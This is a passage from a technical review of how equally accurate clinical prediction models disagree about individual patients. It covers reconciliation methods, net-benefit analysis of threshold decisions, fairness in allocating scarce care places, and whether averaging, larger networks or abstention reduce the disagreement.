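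The guarantee covers agreement between the models but not whether their predictions are true, since outcomes can't fully determine individual risks. Two forecasters who both give every day a 50% chance of rain agree completely, even if each day's weather was certain in advance. The models may also still disagree about up to a share α of patients. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these few cases to a panel of experts or, where a person clearly prefers one decision, using whichever prediction leads to it.

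### Reconciliation in practice

The theory requires many new patients, and the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). Narrowing the tolerated gap, ε, from 20 points to 2, which a clinic with a 10% threshold might want, multiplies that number by 100. Using the same held-out patients to settle repeated disputes also risks fitting the models to chance features of those patients, though Roth and colleagues describe a version of the method that limits this risk, so that one data set can be used for many challenges to a model.

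In the first empirical test of the procedure, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, 2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that predict outcomes such as reoffending, income and credit risk. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical maximum ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement nearly always fell to zero, and the models' errors also fell.

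The test was lenient for medical purposes. It counted only gaps of more than 20 percentage points as disagreement, so two models that gave someone risks of 5% and 24% would have counted as agreeing. The models in a pair could also start with Brier scores as much as 0.05 apart, and a model that much worse than its partner is easy to refute. None of the data were clinical. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a whole collection of models one after another, the result depended on the order, which can be as arbitrary as the choice of seed. On the income data, one order gave a final mean squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146.

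Haghighat and colleagues reduce this arbitrariness by always starting with the pairs of models that disagree most. They use held-out patients to find which model in a pair performs worse where the two disagree. They keep a correction to that model only if it passes a check on those patients, then apply it to new patients on whom the same two models disagree in the same direction. The correction moves the weaker model's predictions partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average prediction of all the models. Moving towards the average reduces disagreement even if the average is wrong, whereas Roth and colleagues' correction depends only on outcomes.

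A procedure that looks for disagreement cannot find an error that all the models share. Agreement also does not mean that a case is clear. For 50.4% of the images in one collection, Singh and Pakrashi's eight classifiers were unanimous but the people who labelled the images were not. Some of that difference arises because about 51 people labelled each image, and a single dissenter was enough to break their unanimity. Models can also agree for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues found that networks that gave the same answer to the same case could differ in which inputs seemed to matter most. Such networks may disagree when they are applied to a new kind of patient.

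Haghighat and colleagues add a step called local patching to catch shared errors. For each new patient, it finds similar held-out patients and checks whether a model's predictions for them are mostly too high or mostly too low. If so, it shifts the new patient's prediction to compensate, unless the same shift would worsen the Brier score among the similar patients.

Another of their steps suits medicine less well. If a recorded outcome contradicts a confident average prediction from all the models, this step treats the case as an outlier and changes the outcome to match the models more closely. This makes sense where the record is probably wrong. But among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 2%, about 20 will have the outcome, and changing their records would train the models to predict that such patients are safe.

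## When disagreement changes a patient's care

Two models can give a patient very different risks and still lead to the same treatment, because clinicians usually act on whether the risk passes a threshold or how it ranks against other patients' risks. For the same reason, a small difference between the models' risks can lead to opposite treatments.

### Wide spreads and unstable decisions

Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 7%. One patient's predicted risks follow a bell curve across replicas, with a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the patient's predicted risk is above it in about 75% of replicas and below it in 25%. Two replicas picked at random fall on opposite sides of the threshold with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 38%.

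A second patient's predicted risk averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. This spread is more than three times as wide as the first patient's, but the threshold is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. About 1 in 1,000 pairs of replicas give this patient opposite recommendations. The flip rate therefore depends on how many standard deviations separate the patient's average from the threshold, and it can't be predicted well from the spread alone.

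A different recommendation changes care only if the clinician follows it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that research on conflicting models generally does not test whether the conflicts affect people's final decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* leaves the effect on clinical decisions and patient outcomes to future work. It is largely unknown how many of the changed recommendations counted in flip rates lead to different treatment.

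### When places are limited

Some services have a fixed number of places and give them to the patients with the highest predicted risks, so the cutoff for each patient depends on everyone else's predictions. If the last place in a care programme goes to someone with a risk of 38%, the patient whose predicted risk averages 40% is above the cutoff in 58% of replicas, and two replicas disagree about this patient 49% of the time. The patient who averages 9% never gets a place. The same predictions thus produce unstable decisions for the 9% patient under a 7% threshold and for the 40% patient when places are limited.

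When only κ places are available, *top-κ ambiguity*, a measure from *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), can be used to check whether any model with nearly equal accuracy would rank a person among the top κ.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a programme with partly synthetic records based on those of a large hospital. The real hospital automatically enrolled patients in the top 3% of risk scores and flagged those in the top 45% for their doctors to consider. In each simulation, models ranked 1,000 patients by their chance of having at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers produced models with nearly equal accuracy in four ways, including resampling the training data and changing the predictors.

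Two lists chosen at random from these models gave the same outcome for about 95% of patients. In a programme with 250 places for 1,000 patients, switching from one list to the other would take places from 25 patients and give them to 25 others, so the choice of model would decide one place in ten. When the team resampled the training data, almost every one of about 1,000 networks produced a different list.

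### What a wrong decision costs

Decision theory offers some reassurance about unstable decisions near a threshold, where treating and not treating have similar expected value. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) explains that a threshold implies an exchange rate between benefits and harms. Suppose clinicians have no preference between treating and not treating a patient with a 2% risk. To them, a 2% chance of treating someone who needs it balances a 98% chance of treating someone who doesn't, so the benefit of a needed treatment must be worth 49 times the harm of an unneeded one.

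*Net benefit* uses this exchange rate to put benefits and harms on one scale. At a threshold of z,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × z/(1 − z),

where n is the number of patients. A true positive is a treated patient who would have had the outcome, and a false positive is a treated patient who would not. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

For a patient whose correct risk is p, the expected net benefit of treatment is

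p − (1 − p) × z/(1 − z) = (p − z)/(1 − z).

The loss from a wrong decision, measured in needed treatments, is |p − z|/(1 − z), where p is the patient's correct risk and z is the treatment threshold. It is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Take 100 patients with a correct risk of 9% and a threshold of 7%. If none are treated, nine miss a treatment they need and 91 avoid one they don't need. At this threshold, the harm of an unneeded treatment is 7/93 of the benefit of a needed one, so sparing 91 people is worth 6.8 needed treatments. The net loss is about 2.2 needed treatments.

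The table applies this to three kinds of patient, assuming the replicas' average prediction is correct. Losses are measured in needed treatments per 100 patients.

| Correct risk | Standard deviation | Replicas that would not treat | Pairs of replicas that disagree | Cost if nobody is treated | Average cost of seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3 points | 25% | 38% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 22% | 10 points | 7% | 12% | 16 | 1.1 |
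| 40% | 10 points | 0.05% | 0.1% | 35 | 0.02 |

Models that differ only in their random seed disagree about patients with a 22% risk a third as often as about patients with a 9% risk, but the disagreement does the 22% group twice as much harm. The flip rate is a poor guide to harm because it counts every changed decision equally.

Over a whole population, the loss grows roughly with the square of the spread, so modest noise does little damage in total. Doubling the spread doubles both the number of patients close enough to the threshold to receive a wrong decision and the average loss from each wrong decision.

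### The value of better predictions

Sadatsafavi and colleagues used net benefit to estimate how much a hospital loses because a model's development sample was limited. They call this loss the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI. Nobody knows the correct model, so they let bootstrap models stand in for it, one at a time:

1. Refit the model on a bootstrap sample and treat its predictions as the correct risks.
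2. Under those risks, calculate the net benefit of using the original model, of treating everyone, and of treating exactly the patients whose correct risk is above the threshold.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and average each result.
4. Subtract the best average achievable without the correct model, which comes from using the original model, treating everyone or treating nobody, from the average achieved with the correct risks.

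A test of this on 1,000 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I used a threshold of 2%. The net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for using the model and 0.0489 for using the correct risks. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was therefore 0.0005, equivalent to five needed treatments per 10,000 patients. That loss is small, but the model's advantage over treating everyone was only 0.0006, so perfect predictions would have nearly doubled it. There was also a 27% chance that the model was not the best available strategy.

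With all 40,830 patients, the EVPI at this threshold was below 0.00001. The squared-spread rule predicts a drop of about this size, because the variance of the predictions is inversely proportional to the sample size. So for a simple regression built on a large trial, sampling variation barely affects the average benefit.

The result may not carry over to neural networks. Sadatsafavi and colleagues advise caution with machine learning models because the method assumes that the model's form is correct. An error shared by every bootstrap model would not count as a loss.

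Sadatsafavi and colleagues later applied the same idea to testing a model in new patients. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) estimates the net benefit lost because a limited validation sample may lead people to choose the wrong strategy. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) proposes choosing the size of a validation study partly by the probability that it will identify the best strategy. These methods help people decide whether to adopt a model, but they don't measure how consistent its results are for a particular patient.

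Making models agree can also lower net benefit. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives an example with eight patients and a treatment threshold of 50%. Correcting one model with the reconciliation procedure of Roth and colleagues changes one patient's recommendation from correct to incorrect and raises the hospital's loss. The procedure improves Brier scores, which measure accuracy at every level of risk, but a treatment decision depends only on accuracy around the threshold.

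### Where the reassurance fails

The argument that unstable decisions do little harm holds only if predictions stay fairly close to the correct risk. When they do not, as for the patients at 22% risk in the table, people who clearly need treatment can go untreated because of the choice of seed. If these cases are rare, they may not show up in a population average.

The threshold must also reflect the real balance of benefits and harms. For GUSTO-I, Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate their method with a threshold of 2%, whereas Miller and Blume use 7%, which is about the overall death rate. A death rate does not measure how much good or harm a treatment does. Suppose a hospital uses a 7% threshold. For patients whose correct risk is 7%, about half the replicas predict a risk below the threshold, which would mean no treatment. Leaving these patients untreated does no net harm if 7% is the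 right threshold, but if 2% is right, leaving 100 of them untreated does as much net harm as withholding 5.1 needed treatments.

The right threshold can also differ between patients. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have a 0.5% predicted risk of prostate cancer, with an uncertainty interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy wherever his true risk falls in that range. A healthy 40-year-old, who has more to gain from early detection, might want more information because his risk could be as high as 10%.

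Besides treating or not treating, a clinician can ask for more information. This is often most useful when the patient's predicted risk is near the threshold, where a further test can most easily change the decision. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, the clinician might seek further evidence before acting. The cost formula counts only the harm of a wrong final choice, so it omits the value of knowing that a prediction is unstable.

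Finally, patients use predicted risks for more than one decision. For the patient whose predicted risk averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, half the pairs of replicas would differ by more than 9.5 points. The hospital would treat the patient either way, but the patient might make different choices about work, family or further treatment. A relative of someone with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues that a consultant had given a "70% chance of survival". The relative later wondered how reliable the figure was, and thought that knowing its uncertainty might have led to different treatment. Net benefit at a single threshold does not account for these effects.

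### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs a patient

If two models have the same net benefit across all patients, that measure gives no reason to choose one over the other, even when a particular patient would be treated under only one of them. People disagree about whether a patient who misses out on treatment because of the choice of model has a moral complaint.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose main examples are hiring and lending, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. They call a decision arbitrary when the method behind it serves the decision-maker's aims badly. A lender with a poor method loses money but has no general duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. Jain and colleagues adopt this definition and conclude that a model from the Rashomon set cannot be arbitrary, since it serves the decision-maker's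 aims. Creel and Hellman do see a moral problem when many institutions use the same or similar models, because the same people may then be shut out everywhere.

Creel and Hellman also allow an exception where another right requires decisions not to be arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* argues that medicine is such a case because patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent, and they "cannot meaningfully consent" to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. This argument relies on the exception and does not dispute Creel and Hellman's general claim. It is persuasive because doctors, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in the individual's interests. The paper leaves ethicists and lawyers to decide how far the right to consistent treatment extends.

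A hospital that uses one fixed network gives two patients with identical records the same prediction, even though the network's random seed was arbitrary. The argument from consistency therefore applies only when the hospital retrains the network or another hospital uses a different one, since a patient's recommendation can then change even if their health has not. The argument from consent applies even with one fixed network. A patient who hears that their records point to surgery might choose differently on learning that a quarter of equally good models would lead to the opposite recommendation. A doctor can tell them this only if the developer has trained the other models and reported how they disagree.

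Some philosophers argue that scarce places should be allocated less consistently, with some randomness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a *claim* to a good if fairness is a reason for them to receive it. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. If one claim is slightly stronger, the person with the weaker claim still deserves some chance. A lottery weighted by claims of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the two people a 60% and a 40% chance. The paper argues that basing these chances on one naively chosen model is unfair when predictions for the same person vary widely between models.

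In the healthcare simulation, a limited lottery of this kind only slightly reduced the share of places that went to qualified patients, meaning those who would have enough chronic illnesses the next year. Three quarters of the places went to the patients with the highest predictions, and a weighted lottery among the next-ranked patients filled the rest, with twice as many patients in the draw as places left. With 250 places and 32% of patients qualified, 86.9% of places went to qualified patients under the lottery, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% under the ordinary rankings. With 500 places and 55% qualified, the shares were 88.5% and about 90%.

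The simulation gives weaker support to the idea that ordinary rankings are unfair. Depending on how the team produced the models, 10% to 30% of qualified patients received no place under any of them. But the study counted patients as either qualified or not, ignoring how much each would benefit. If the models consistently put the sickest patients first, some less sick patients would miss out every time, which many people would consider fair. The study also compared the models' lists with all lists that would have included the same number of qualified patients. The hospital could not have identified those lists when it allocated the places, because doing so requires knowing who later became ill.

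### Whether some groups face more disagreement

Several studies have found more variation in some groups than in others. Riley and colleagues describe a model of acute care use after patients start chemotherapy, whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian patients, White patients or those of other ethnic groups. In the MIMIC-III and Stanford studies, the differences between groups were partly due to differing death rates and group sizes.

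A group's outcome rate can produce such a difference even if the model treats every group alike. In Miller and Blume's simulation, which had no demographic groups, retraining a two-layer network on the same 500 patients with new seeds gave the following average widths for the middle 95% of a patient's predictions:

| True risk | Width | Width ÷ p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 6.6 points | 0.52 |
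| 20–30% | 9.9 points | 0.53 |
| 30–40% | 12.4 points | 0.55 |
| 40–50% | 13.7 points | 0.55 |

The last column divides each width by p(1 − p), where p is the middle of the range. This approximately converts the width to the log-odds scale, on which most of these models work, and almost all of the difference between the rows disappears. The width therefore doubles from the first row to the last mostly because it is measured on the probability scale. Even if the network had learned equally well about two groups, predictions for a group with a 45% outcome rate would be about twice as unstable, in percentage points, as predictions for a group with a 15% rate.

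The threshold determines which group has more unstable decisions. Suppose replicas' predictions for each patient in one group average 3% risk with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and predictions for each patient in another group average 9% with a standard deviation of 3 points. At a 7% threshold, two replicas disagree about 38% of the time in the higher-risk group and almost never in the lower-risk one. At a 2% threshold, they disagree 2% of the time in the higher-risk group and 27% in the lower-risk one.

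A fairer comparison would match patients from different groups on average predicted risk, then compare the spread of their predictions. Any remaining gap would suggest that the model had learned less about one group, perhaps because the training data included too few similar patients. More data from that group might fix this. A gap caused entirely by differences in outcome rates would also disadvantage the patients concerned, but more data would do less to reduce it.

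Stable predictions can also be unfair. In the healthcare simulation, race was not an input, and the team searched the similarly performing models for the list that treated Black and White patients most equally. Even on that list, the selected Black patients had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the selected White patients. This suggests that Black patients still had to be sicker to get a place, which measuring disagreement between the models would not have revealed.

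### What guidelines and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance on reporting clinical prediction models to cover both regression and machine learning. It lists what researchers should disclose about a model but sets no limit on how unstable the model's predictions may be.

Ten months later, several of the same people, writing with Riley, said that researchers still generally ignored the uncertainty of individual predictions. They proposed that developers supply what others need to calculate it, such as all 1,000 bootstrap models, the estimated errors of a regression's weights, or the original data with code. They also proposed that reviewers rate a model with very uncertain predictions as at high risk of bias under PROBAST, a tool for assessing prediction studies, especially if no good study has tested the model in new patients.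 These recommendations have no legal force.

Their proposals mainly concern sampling variation. Miller and Blume add a checklist that also addresses seed noise. It covers how widely a patient's risk varies across retrainings, how often the patient's classification changes, which modelling choices cause the instability, and whether the least stable groups are close to a treatment threshold.

The law in Europe is less clear. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* raises the question of whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act and related data rules already cover conflicting predictions from equally good models, but leaves the answer to legal experts.

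## Whether larger models, averaging or abstention reduce the disagreement

A developer whose replicas disagree about patients can train a larger network, average several networks, or withhold predictions when the replicas conflict. The effect of network size is the most disputed. A larger, more flexible network can learn the true pattern more closely, but it can also fit more noise.

### Fifteen hundred medical imaging networks

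In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They took networks pre-trained on everyday photographs, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialised one, and trained the whole network on the medical images. They did this with 50 seeds for each combination of dataset and four network designs, 1,000 networks in total, and trained 500 more to compare two sizes of one design.

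Their measure of agreement starts from the probability that two of the M networks, picked at random, give an image the same diagnosis:

PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [M(M − 1)],

where n_c is the number of networks that choose diagnosis c. Some networks must coincide by necessity. With 50 networks and two diagnoses, even a 25–25 split leaves 49% of pairs in agreement. *Adjusted pairwise prediction agreement*, or APPA, therefore rescales the result so that the most even split possible scores 0 and unanimity scores 1:

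APPA = (PPA − PPA_min) / (1 − PPA_min).

If 45 of 50 networks predict a tumour and five do not, 82% of pairs agree and APPA is 0.64. If only one network disagrees with the rest, APPA is 0.92.

Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if its APPA is below 1, which happens if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest. By that definition, the share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for blood cells classified with a design called ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasounds classified with EfficientNet-B2. The share would grow with more seeds. Two networks picked at random disagreed on only 0.4% of the blood cells and 10.6% of the ultrasounds. These rates are closer to what a hospital would see if its supplier retrained the model.

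Calling the networks "equally valid" also needs some qualification, because the team treated two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlapped. All but two of the 1,000 passed this test. With 156 ultrasounds in the test set, networks could pass despite large differences in accuracy. Under a stricter test, which compares networks on the same images, only 12% of the other ConvNeXt networks for CT scans were indistinguishable from the one with the best test score. Picking the best of 50 by test score exaggerates its lead, but some of the networks may really have been less accurate.

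In another respect, the study probably understates seed noise, because the seed changed only the starting weights of the last layer. The data order stayed fixed, and every network of a given design began from the same pre-trained weights. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows how much variation shared pre-trained weights can hide. The researchers pre-trained 278 models that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuned each on the same non-medical task. The final pre-training losses all fell within a 5% band, yet accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered far less. These are overall scores on one task, but they are consistent with the results from the copies of BERT that Zhong and colleagues compared.

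### When a larger network agrees more

Lockfisch and colleagues tested the effect of model size by comparing EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters, with EfficientNet-B4, which has 19.5 million. The last column shows the change in the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in unanimous images |
|---|---|---|---|
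| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |

Agreement rose substantially only where accuracy did. This fits the Generalization Disagreement Equality, under which calibrated replicas disagree about as often as they err. It goes against a 2022 argument by Black and colleagues that accuracy gained through complexity should bring more disagreement, because complex models have higher variance. But only two of the five datasets showed large gains, and on CT scans accuracy rose slightly while unanimity fell slightly.

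The net changes also don't show the cases where agreement was lost. With the larger network, predictions became unanimous for 34 of the 156 ultrasounds but stopped being unanimous for 14 others. If a hospital upgraded, some patients' results would newly depend on the seed.

Miller and Blume found that neural networks' predictions vary more than those of logistic regression at equal accuracy. This can be reconciled with the imaging result, because extra flexibility helps only when there is more to learn. A larger image network may recognise features that a smaller one misses. Miller and Blume simulated their outcomes from a logistic equation, so a network could learn little that regression could not, and its extra flexibility fitted chance patterns. Their network with 33,841 adjustable numbers was no more accurate than the one with 281, and its predictions varied more.

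The two studies also measured different things. Lockfisch and colleagues compared diagnoses, whereas Miller and Blume calculated their widths from predicted risks, which can differ widely without changing a diagnosis. A larger network could improve agreement on diagnoses without improving agreement on predicted risks.

### Foundation models and language models

A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. Some foundation models for health records estimate risk by generating possible futures for a patient, which adds chance at the moment of prediction. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* reduces this noise by using probabilities that the model already computes. At each step of a generated future, the model gives some probability that the next event is the outcome. The usual method records only whether the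 outcome occurred. One of the paper's estimators, SCOPE, adds up the step probabilities until the future ends or the outcome occurs. The other, REACH, generates a future in which the outcome cannot occur and calculates

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the outcome would have come next. For a future with three steps at 1%, 2% and 3%, REACH gives 5.9%, where the usual method would give 0 or 1.

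Both estimators are right on average, and the paper proves that REACH never has a higher variance than the usual method. SCOPE's variance can be higher, and its sum can exceed 1. Across 11 outcomes at two health systems, both estimators matched the accuracy of 100 futures generated the usual way with a median of 2.5 to 3.4 times less generated text, and over 80 times less for the rarest outcomes. They make one network's answer repeatable, but a second network trained with another seed could still give a different answer.

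Other foundation models work on ordinary tables of patient data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested three of them against several forms of logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. As the title indicates, calibrated risks were still difficult to obtain with these models. The study measured how close predictions were to the true risks, so it does not show how well replicas of these models would agree with each other.

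Language models can also classify patients once a developer has written each record out as sentences. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned one language model 40 times with different seeds. On diabetes data with 512 training examples, the average accuracy was 78% and two models gave different predictions for 10% of people. On heart disease data, going from 64 to 512 examples raised accuracy from 78% to 82%, but it also raised the share of people with any conflicting prediction from 6% to 18%. The models trained on fewer examples may have disagreed less because they stayed close to their shared starting point.

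Many language models can estimate risk from a written request without further training, but the wording of the request is then another source of disagreement. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models for the risk that each of 50 invented patients would need hospital care. They included up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, and phrased the request in four ways. With GPT-4o mini, risks moved further from the original estimate as details accumulated, whatever the phrasing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this drift was not statistically significant for most phrasings, but asking for formal, logical reasoning shifted the estimates considerably. Because the patients had no outcomes, the experiment could measure how much the estimates changed but not which was best.

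A language model can also give different answers to the same request. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers ran a model ten times on each patient's record, and an automated scorer rated the output. Only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), overall benchmark scores moved by at most one point over five runs, but two runs scored differently on roughly 8% or more of individual questions.

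More capable language models may give more consistent answers. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had language models rate the severity of each disease three times, and used the ratings as an input to predictions of death and readmission. The standard deviation of the ratings was 2.02 with GPT-4o mini and 1.16 with the more capable o3, which also gave more accurate predictions. Three repetitions of a few models are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the results for imaging networks.

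### What averaging removes

Averaging works on seed noise in a predictable way. If one replica's prediction for a patient has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the average of M independent replicas has a standard deviation of

σ / √M.

Averaging five replicas removes 55% of the spread, ten remove 68% and 100 remove 90%. Zech and colleagues measured a fall of 69% when they averaged ten chest X-ray networks. The averaged model's Brier score is at least as good as the mean of its members' scores, by an identity that Eaton and colleagues use, so averaging does not reduce accuracy relative to the average member. Averaging M networks requires training and running all of them, and the returns diminish after the first ten or so.

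Averaging makes decisions more consistent for some patients than for others. For the earlier patient, whose predicted risk averages 9% with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging ten replicas cuts the rate of opposite recommendations at a 7% threshold from 38% to 3%. For a patient with the same spread but an average of 7.3%, the rate falls only from 50% to 47%. Averaging can't reliably produce the same recommendation when the expected prediction is almost on the threshold, though a wrong choice there also does the least harm.

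The square-root rule holds only for independent variation. Replicas share their training patients and often their pre-trained weights. If a share ρ of the variance comes from what they have in common, the average has a variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ at 0.3, averaging ten replicas leaves 61% of the standard deviation, compared with 32% if ρ were 0, and adding more replicas can't reduce it below 55%. For this reason, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) separates disagreement caused by changing the data set from disagreement caused by changing the seed. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training patients, the larger network's predictions for patients near 45% risk spanned 49 percentage points across training samples. Removing all seed noise would narrow that span to about 47 points. With 5,000 training patients, it would narrow the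 span from 15 points to 12, which is a more useful reduction.

Differences between designs also remain after averaging replicas of each design. In the earlier example, design A predicted an average risk of 32% for a patient and design B predicted 18%. Single networks of the two designs typically differed by 17 points, and averages of ten replicas would still differ by 14. A developer could average the two designs' predictions to get 25%. Hospitals that adopted this mixture would then agree, but if design A is right, the prediction is 7 points too low.

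### Withholding a prediction

An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree and pass the case to a clinician. Lockfisch and colleagues tested the strictest version, in which ensembles of two, five or ten networks gave a diagnosis only if every member agreed. Diagnoses became more accurate and generally more consistent, but more images went undiagnosed. On retinal scans, two single ConvNeXt networks agreed on 95.9% of images. Of the images that one ensemble of ten such networks diagnosed, another gave the same diagnosis for 97.4%. The other 2.6% includes images on which the second ensemble abstained.

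For breast ultrasounds, the corresponding figure fell with two of the four designs, from 89.4% to 87.0% with EfficientNet-B2 and from 90.0% to 87.9% with ResNet50. Abstention probably explains this. Suppose that 90% of replicas would diagnose a tumour in a given image. Two single replicas would contradict each other 18% of the time. Ten replicas would all diagnose a tumour 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so two ensembles of ten would almost never contradict each other, but 45% of the time one would give a diagnosis and the other would refer the patient to a doctor. The seed would therefore still affect whether the model or a doctor makes the diagnosis. This is usually safer than contradictory diagnoses, provided doctors have time for the referrals. A less strict rule than unanimity, such as requiring a statistically clear majority, would refer fewer patients.

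Checking whether networks agree cannot reveal an error that they all make, and they made many such errors on the chest X-rays. Every ConvNeXt network misclassified at least 16.9% of cases, but two networks disagreed on only about 3%. When two networks disagree on a yes-or-no finding, exactly one is wrong, so these rates imply that when one network erred on an X-ray, another made the same error about 91% of the time. For breast ultrasounds with EfficientNet-B2, the figure was about 54%, so abstaining when networks disagree can catch a much larger share of the errors there. The X-ray result is also far from what the Generalization Disagreement Equality predicts, although Lockfisch and colleagues expected their networks to satisfy its conditions.

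Banerjee and colleagues look for fragile agreement as well as open conflict. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, score each case by

|average prediction − ½| − local variability.

The first term, the *ensemble margin*, is the distance between the ensemble's prediction and a 50% threshold. The second is how much small changes to the case's numerical representation shift the networks' predictions on average. Cases with low scores go to an expert. A hospital with a 10% threshold would have to measure the margin from 10%. If the ensemble gave a patient a 12% risk and small changes shifted the predictions by 3 percentage points, the score would be 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, and the patient would probably go to a doctor.

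The idea of testing small alterations comes partly from Hamman and colleagues, who applied it to a single model to avoid retraining. Their score correlated with disagreement between the 40 models much more strongly than the predicted probability did on the heart data (0.90 versus 0.46), but only slightly more strongly on the diabetes data (0.95 versus 0.93). They also labelled 20% of hospital readmission predictions as confident but unstable. They based that figure on one model's score, because training 40 models would have taken over five days.

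Banerjee and colleagues drew ensembles from a pool of 100 language models fine-tuned to detect paraphrases. A single model failed to refer about 40% of its errors to an expert, an ensemble of three about 25%, and the whole pool about 15%. Adding models beyond about ten made little further difference. But the system was allowed to refer a large share of cases, up to the error rate plus 15 percentage points, or nearly a third for this task. They also assumed that the expert is always right, though radiologists often disagree even with their own earlier readings. None of the tests used clinical data.

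Referring whole groups of patients about whom models seem prone to disagree may not work, although it would be simpler. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* ranked groups of hospital patients by how much models' performance differed on them. The rankings from two parts of the data had a correlation of only 0.03.

### Resolving the disagreement or showing it

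Reconciliation corrects models where they conflict, using patients with known outcomes. Haghighat and colleagues tested their version on 25 models at a time, with data on income, reoffending, moving house and travel to work. They defined a conflict as two predictions more than 5 points apart. Pairwise reconciliation cut the rate of conflict by 91% to 99.8%. Compared with averaging the 25 models, it changed accuracy by −0.7% to +2.6%.

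These figures measure agreement within one set of models after the team had edited them to agree. The experiment did not measure whether a second team, starting with different models, would arrive at the same risk, which might matter more to a patient. Reconciliation brought predictions only 1% to 5% closer to the outcomes of similar people, so errors shared by all the models mostly remained.

Local patching, which corrects each model using similar people's outcomes, improved that measure by 6% to 14%. But the measure is a poor guide, because it averages absolute gaps between a predicted risk and outcomes of 0 or 1. If 30% of similar people have the outcome, the correct prediction of 0.30 has an average gap of 0.42, which is larger than the gap of 0.30 for a prediction of zero. Patching on its own also reduced accuracy by up to 4%.

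In the Karolinska Institutet interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), the researcher Farhad Abtahi describes the opposite approach. The proposal, called MEDLEY, would run many different models in parallel and show clinicians where the models disagree. To avoid overwhelming them, the default screen would show the consensus and a summary of the uncertainty. In a difficult case, a doctor could open the minority views and information on the data behind each model.

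In a demonstration, the team ran over 30 language models on invented cases. Agreement ranged from about 48% for complex conditions to over 90% for well-established diagnoses. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean suggested a genetic condition that all the others missed. A unanimity rule would have withheld a diagnosis, and a majority vote would have discarded the suggestion.

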